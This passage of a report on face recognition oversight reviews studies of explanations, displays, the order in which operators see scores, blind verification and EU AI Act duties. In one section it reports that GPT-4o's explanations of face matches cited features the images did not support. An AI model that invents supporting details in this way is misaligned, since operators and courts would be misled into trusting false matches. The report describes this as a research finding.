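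The researchers also had one model make a final decision using the scores of two others, with or without their justifications. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The best result was 1.17% with scores alone and 1.22% with scores and justifications. When the deciding model was also given the photographs, the best result was 1.08% without justifications and 1.06% with them. The justifications evidently added little to the scores and images, though a person might use them better than the model did.

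Few agencies would want these language models to make the decision. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, Gemma missed 21% of genuine pairs, while three specialist face recognition algorithms missed about 6%. One compromise is to use a specialist algorithm for the decision and a language model to explain the result.

Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) tried something close to this in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, 10,000 pairs of faces from a difficult collection that includes surveillance images and extreme angles. GPT-4o correctly rejected 76.9% of the different-person pairs when it had specialist algorithms' scores but not their decisions, and 98.6% when it had both.

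The explanations did not improve as reliably. Even when the verdict was right, they often relied on details that nobody could verify from the images. For one pair, a profile and a frontal view, GPT-4o correctly answered "match" and cited the forehead, jawline, nose, hairline and ears, among other features. Sony and colleagues point out that the images did not support all of these details. They also devised a numerical measure of the explanations, but it tests whether the wording resembles that of explanations for genuine pairs, and they acknowledge that an invented detail could pass.

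Because GPT-4o's verdicts moved so far towards the algorithms' decisions, it would probably produce a fluent list of similarities to support an algorithm's false match. Newer models may invent fewer details, but an accurate description of two lookalikes would still mostly list real similarities.

### The Facewise experiment

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested a display with highlighted features on 146 US airport security officers, who check identities for a living. The officers judged 80 pairs of faces with a simulated system called Facewise. The study aimed to validate the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, a checklist of nine criteria for trustworthy AI systems based on standards for American intelligence reports.

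Half of the officers used a plain version, which showed only whether it had judged the faces "same" or "different". The other half used a version designed to do well on the checklist. It added tick and cross marks to show whether the identity document was valid, a confidence percentage, warnings when the system was uncertain and a "View Details" button. The details included highlighted facial features, probabilities of similarity and dissimilarity, and information about the people whose photographs were used to train the system.

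| Measure | Plain version | Transparent version | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.18 | 4.62 | .023 |
| Trust, second questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 4.26 | .188 |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 77% | .097 |
| Average response time | 11.3 seconds | 13.3 seconds | .010 |

The transparent version significantly raised trust on one of the two questionnaires. It did not significantly change accuracy, although the figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.5 percentage points to a gain of about 4.5. Officers took two seconds longer over each decision with it.

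The benefit of this extra trust is doubtful. The system was right on more than 95% of the easy pairs but only about 60% of the hard ones, most of which showed siblings. Its overall accuracy was about 78%, so officers in both groups did no better than if they had accepted every verdict. Salehi and colleagues did not analyse whether officers trusted the system more when it was right. The confidence percentage may not have helped them do so, because it came from applying a normal curve to the distance between the pair's result and the threshold, not from how often the system had been right on similar pairs.

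Even a large gain in accuracy would not have shown that the highlighted features helped, because officers got all the additions together. The highlights might have helped while the confidence percentage misled officers, or the other way round, and the averages could look the same. Officers also saw the highlights only if they pressed a button. To find out what the highlights contribute, researchers would need to compare two displays that are otherwise identical.

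### Liking an explanation and using it

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether heat maps or written explanations help people reject false face matches. (The "explanatory information" that Kokje and colleagues tested was a similarity percentage.) Some research measures only which explanations people prefer. In *Subjective performance assessment protocol for visual explanations-based face verification explainability*, people compared heat maps from two tools, for both right and wrong decisions by the system. These preferences may help a developer choose between tools, but a more convincing map could do more harm when the system has made a false match.

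The closest evidence on decisions comes from a different task, spotting deepfakes (images that AI has generated or altered). In *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), 381 UK residents judged faces with help from an AI system. Visual explanations raised their accuracy and trust, but did not make their reliance on the system more appropriate. With the added information, participants frequently accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Heat maps may also suit deepfakes better than false matches, because a fake may contain a visible flaw that the map can highlight, while two genuine photographs of different people contain no such flaw.

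Heat maps did not help people spot a badly trained system either. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, showed 40 people heat maps from pairs of face recognition models. One model in each pair was trained on balanced data. The other was biased, because its training data showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. When the dark-skinned faces were limited to front views, participants chose the balanced model 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When the light-skinned faces were limited, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = .005). The statistical test treats repeated choices by the same person as independent, so the second result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

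*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for software that recognises facial expressions. Explanations based on facial action units, which are small movements such as raising an eyebrow, improved people's appropriate trust in the system. The versions that included text also improved people's understanding of it. This may be because people can see a raised eyebrow and already associate it with surprise. The shape of a nose is much weaker evidence of who somebody is, since many people have similar noses.

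### Comparing features without a machine

The untrained reviewers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues caught most false matches without any display, so a feature display needs to improve on that performance. It should also work better than telling operators to compare the faces feature by feature, an instruction that takes almost no effort to give.

There are good reasons to expect such an instruction to help. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, as a whole, but *Understanding face matching* cites several findings that suggest they match strangers' faces more feature by feature. For instance, they do better when they have longer to look, and they are good at matching computer-generated faces that differ in only one feature.

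The benefit depends on the feature. Megreya and Bindemann (2018), in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, found that people matched faces more accurately when told to attend to the eyebrows. Telling them to attend to the eyes made no difference, and telling them to attend to the ears made them less accurate. The eyebrow instruction also helped with a second set of faces, which included photographs taken on different days, but not with faces of another race.

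*Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* (Megreya, 2018) found that a general instruction to compare faces feature by feature had no effect on people's matching. Telling people to judge each face as a whole made them faster but less accurate.

These results suggest that even a faithful heat map may not help operators, because it highlights whatever affected the algorithm's score, and people may not be good at judging those features. If the ears mattered most to the algorithm, the map would direct operators to the feature that made Megreya and Bindemann's participants less accurate. Designers might do better to choose the features by testing which ones help people, and to repeat the test with the kinds of faces and photographs that operators will see.

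Forensic examiners compare faces feature by feature and get good results, but they take far longer than an officer watching ten gates could spare. Their method is more practical for an investigator with a few strong candidates.

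## Should operators judge the faces before they see the score?

Labels, scores, colours and heat maps usually appear beside the faces, so operators see the system's result before they form their own view. An agency can reverse that order. The operator compares the faces and records an answer, which the software locks before showing the system's result. The operator can then change the answer, but the log keeps both versions.

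### How judging first should help

The argument for judging the faces first is that it reduces anchoring, the tendency for a first figure or opinion to influence later judgements. An operator who sees "match" first may look for similarities and find enough of them. One who has already recorded "probably different people" has to change that answer to follow the system, and may wonder why the two differ. Withholding the result also seems more dependable than telling operators to disregard it, which had no clear benefit in the experiment with a copy of the Italian police system.

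The log is useful even when the operator follows the system in the end. If it shows that the operator switched from "different people" to "same person" after seeing a score of 0.97, a supervisor or a court can see that the score changed the decision. When a specialist records a judgement before seeing the score, a detective also gets evidence that is independent of the score.

But judging the faces first also carries a risk, because people can become attached to their own first answer. They may then overrule more of the system's correct results, and if the system is accurate, this could cause more errors than it prevents.

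Judging first also takes time. Officers at a passport gate do not normally compare the faces of travellers the system accepts. If they spent ten seconds on each of a million travellers, the comparisons would take about 2,800 hours. At the error rate of the Sydney passport officers, they would also reject about 60,000 genuine travellers at first and have to reconsider each one when the system disagreed.

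Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, found a similar trade-off when they varied how often a system passed cases to a person. When the system deferred more often, sensitivity was higher, but people had a heavier workload, completed fewer cases and trusted the system less. This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied how many cases people received, not whether they judged before seeing advice.

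In some jobs the operator can't avoid knowing the system's result. The officer at a British referrals desk sees only passengers the gates have rejected, and the operator in a surveillance van sees only faces that have reached the threshold. Delaying the score would hide how strong the match was, but not the result. Judging the faces first suits an investigator with a candidate list better, though every face is on that list because the system rated it as similar.

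### A label beside the faces or after a first answer

In their February 2026 paper, Kokje and colleagues varied whether people saw advice before or after judging a pair of faces. Each of the 86 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs. In one block they had no help, and in another FaceNet's label appeared beside the faces. In the remaining block they answered first, then saw the label and answered again only if it differed from their answer. FaceNet was right on 92.5% of the pairs, and nobody saw a score. The table gives the share of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages.

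| | Label beside the faces | Judging first: first answer | Judging first: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 94.0% | 89.4% | 95.7% |
| System wrong | 72% | 74% | 62% |
| All pairs | 92.3% | 88.3% | 93.2% |

People did better with the system's help than without it, whether or not they judged the faces first, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. But judging first led to significantly more correct answers when the system was right and significantly fewer when it was wrong, the opposite of what its supporters would hope for.

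When the system was wrong, most of the participants' mistakes were ones they had already made on their own. On about 26% of the pairs that FaceNet got wrong, the participant's first answer was wrong too, so no label appeared and nothing prompted a second look. A score might help in these cases, because a borderline one could warn operators that their agreement with the system means little. Mueller and colleagues' participants rated each pair before seeing the score, but the system made no errors, so the study could not test this.

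Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9% when people judged first. The 0.9% excludes errors that people shared with the system, which made up another 1.9%. With those included, participants ended up agreeing with the system's mistakes on 2.8% of pairs.

Even the 0.9% is less reassuring than it looks, because in every one of those cases people abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong label. If they would have made the same unaided errors in the other block, where labels appeared beside the faces, wrong labels misled them there on only about 0.2% of pairs. These percentages are uncertain because FaceNet made only nine errors in the experiment, but they don't support the idea that judging first protects people from wrong labels. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk settings such as passport control. That is hard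 to accept for this version, in which more of the system's errors went uncorrected.

Participants were at least selective about changing their minds. They disagreed with the system on about 15 of every 100 pairs, and switched to its answer in 59% of the disagreements where it was right but only 16% of those where it was wrong. They were noticeably more accurate than if they had tossed a coin after each disagreement, which would have given an accuracy of about 90.4%.

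After each disagreement, participants also rated their confidence in the final answer from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rejected a wrong label than when they made either kind of mistake. But when they changed a wrong answer to the right one, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. Kokje and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards advice that contradicts people's earlier judgements. A simpler explanation is that people have reason to feel unsure after changing an answer, and that the pairs on which they correctly reject the label are probably easier. Participants did not rate their confidence when the label appeared beside the faces, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the order affected confidence.

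Letting operators choose when to see the advice did not help either. In another experiment from the same paper, 80 people judged half of their pairs with the label on the screen and half with it hidden until they pressed a key. They pressed the key on 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. They tended to follow the label when they revealed it. When they left it hidden, they avoided some of the system's errors but lost the benefit of its correct answers.

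Hua's honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), found no benefit from judging first. In its first experiment, 74 people judged each pair of faces, saw the label from a system that was 95% accurate, and answered again. Hua compared them with 74 people from an earlier study who had seen the label beside the faces. Hua expected those who judged first to overrule more of the system's errors, but their accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs fell from about 78% before they saw the label to 64.5% afterwards. The other group got 68.2% of such pairs right. The gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, since one group saw four system errors and the other two.

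### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have proposed a stricter order of work called Linear Sequential Unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. This should prevent circular reasoning, in which the examiner sees a clear detail in the suspect's print and then "finds" it in the smudged mark. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method also restricts later changes to the first analysis and requires the examiner to document them.

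In 2021, Dror and Kukucka proposed an expanded version, LSU-E, which covers other kinds of expert decision and all the information that goes into them. The expert starts with the actual evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the order of the remaining information should depend on how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. A similarity score is relevant and fairly objective, which favours showing it early, but it can also bias the operator, which favours showing it late. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), Dror argues that even relevant information can cause bias, and that the way to deal with this is to control the order in which the expert sees the information.

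Stewart and Kukucka suggest two ways to apply LSU-E to face searches. The more cautious one is to hide the scores and any biographical details and shuffle the candidates. The other is to reveal the scores only after the operator has recorded a decision, and to document any change. They acknowledge that this second approach may not prevent bias, but it would show how the score influenced the operator. They also suggest adding lookalikes who cannot be guilty, such as people who died before the crime. An operator who picks one has certainly made a mistake, so an agency could use these faces to estimate error rates in real casework, where it seldom learns whether an operator was right.

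The Dutch police already use much of this method for fingerprints, as Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. Their software withholds the reference print until the examiner has finished and locked the analysis of the mark. The examiner colours each feature green, yellow or red to record how certain it is, and uses blue for anything noticed only after seeing the reference print. These colours resemble a traffic-light display but show the examiner's confidence instead of the system's.

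The Dutch candidate list leaves out names but still shows scores. Gibb and Riemen report that the police were considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, and that this needed more research. They worry that if 95% of matches are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the rest of the list or skip it. Experiments by Dror and colleagues give this some support, since examiners spent longer on a matching print when it was at the top of the list. Missed matches are a serious problem in fingerprint work. In an FBI study that Gibb and Riemen cite, examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5% of cases, compared with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

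There is little direct evidence that putting information in a better order reduces bias. In *Bias is persistent* (2025), 308 people without professional training used a risk scale to assess an offender from a written case. Irrelevant details biased their assessments, and presenting the case information in order of relevance did not protect them. Sequential unmasking for faces has an advantage over ordering by relevance, because the operator records a judgement before seeing the score, and that judgement stays on record even if the score sways the final answer.

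### A second person who does not know the first answer

Stewart and Kukucka also recommend blind verification, in which a qualified colleague repeats the comparison without knowing the first person's answer. Gibb and Riemen explain that ordinary checking is weaker because the second examiner may be reluctant to contradict a respected senior colleague, or may hear beforehand that the case is an easy identification.

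Suppose two reviewers each accept 21% of false matches and 67% of genuine pairs, as the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study did with the hardest false matches. If both must answer "same" and their errors are unrelated, only 4.4% of false matches get through, but they also confirm only 45% of genuine matches. In practice most people misjudge certain faces, so the share of false matches accepted would lie between 4.4% and 21%. It moves towards 21% if the second reviewer knows the first answer, and could do so if both see the same misleading score, even when neither knows the other's decision.

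In the Dutch system, two examiners each do a full comparison without seeing the other's work. If they disagree, three more examine the prints separately and then meet to discuss them. If they still cannot agree, the most cautious opinion prevails. The police may skip this step when other fingerprints have already identified the same person.

These checks are not completely blind. The two examiners receive the prints only after a colleague has declared a possible match, so they know someone found the prints similar. An agency could weaken that clue by mixing in pairs the colleague had rejected, but this would take more work.

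### What hiding a good score throws away

The objection to hiding scores is that it discards evidence from a system that is usually more accurate than the operator. Suppose a well-calibrated score gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of the same person, but the operator thinks the faces are different. The Sydney officers rejected 6% of valid photographs and 86% of fraudulent ones, so a rejection by one of them multiplies the odds that the faces belong to different people by about 14. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and the prior odds were even, the combined odds are still about 70 to 1 in favour of the same person. An operator who never sees the score would rely on the weaker evidence and probably get the answer wrong.

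The Netherlands Forensic Institute has developed ways to use fingerprint scores as evidence instead of hiding them. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* explains how to convert the scores into likelihood ratios, which can give examiners more information, especially when they are unsure. According to the paper, developers design the scores to select candidates, not to express the strength of evidence, so an agency would have to convert them before relying on them.

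Removing the scores from a candidate list discards only part of the system's evidence, because the system has already used the scores to choose the candidates. Shuffling the list can do more damage. If the right person is in a shuffled list of 20, an operator who starts at the top will see an average of nine or ten lookalikes first. If the operator wrongly accepts one lookalike in 50 and stops at the first convincing face, the chance of choosing an innocent person before reaching the right one is about 17%, compared with zero when the right person is listed first. Requiring operators to examine the whole list before choosing would reduce this risk but take longer.

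Delaying the score answers much of the objection, because the operator still receives the evidence. But the operator may give it too little weight. Kokje and colleagues' participants kept 41% of their wrong first answers after the system had correctly contradicted them. An agency could instead have a computer combine the operator's first judgement with the score, as Phillips and colleagues did. That method needs a judgement made without seeing the score, which is a good reason to record one even if the operator never gets to revise it.

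### What the rules require

Several duties in the European Union's AI Act are relevant to displays. Article 14 addresses automation bias. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the agencies that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 26 requires those agencies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A calibrated score with an explanation could help to meet these duties, but so could a label or a colour with clear instructions. A score of 0.562 on an unexplained scale would be hard to interpret.

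Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, but it does not require either of them to judge the faces before seeing the score, or the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. The rule does not apply to a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be. EU or national lawmakers can also waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

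None of these duties yet applied to biometric systems in December 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. However, public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, according to the compliance company Modulos.

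Professional guidance is no more specific about scores. Stewart and Kukucka cite the US National Commission on Forensic Science, which in 2015 urged examiners to base their conclusions only on the physical evidence. This advice clearly rules out using a suspect's criminal record, but a similarity score is harder to classify because a computer derives it from the same images the examiner is comparing. Frontex's guidelines for passport gates leave the score optional. An agency could therefore follow all these rules whether it showed the score from the start, revealed it after a first judgement or left it out.
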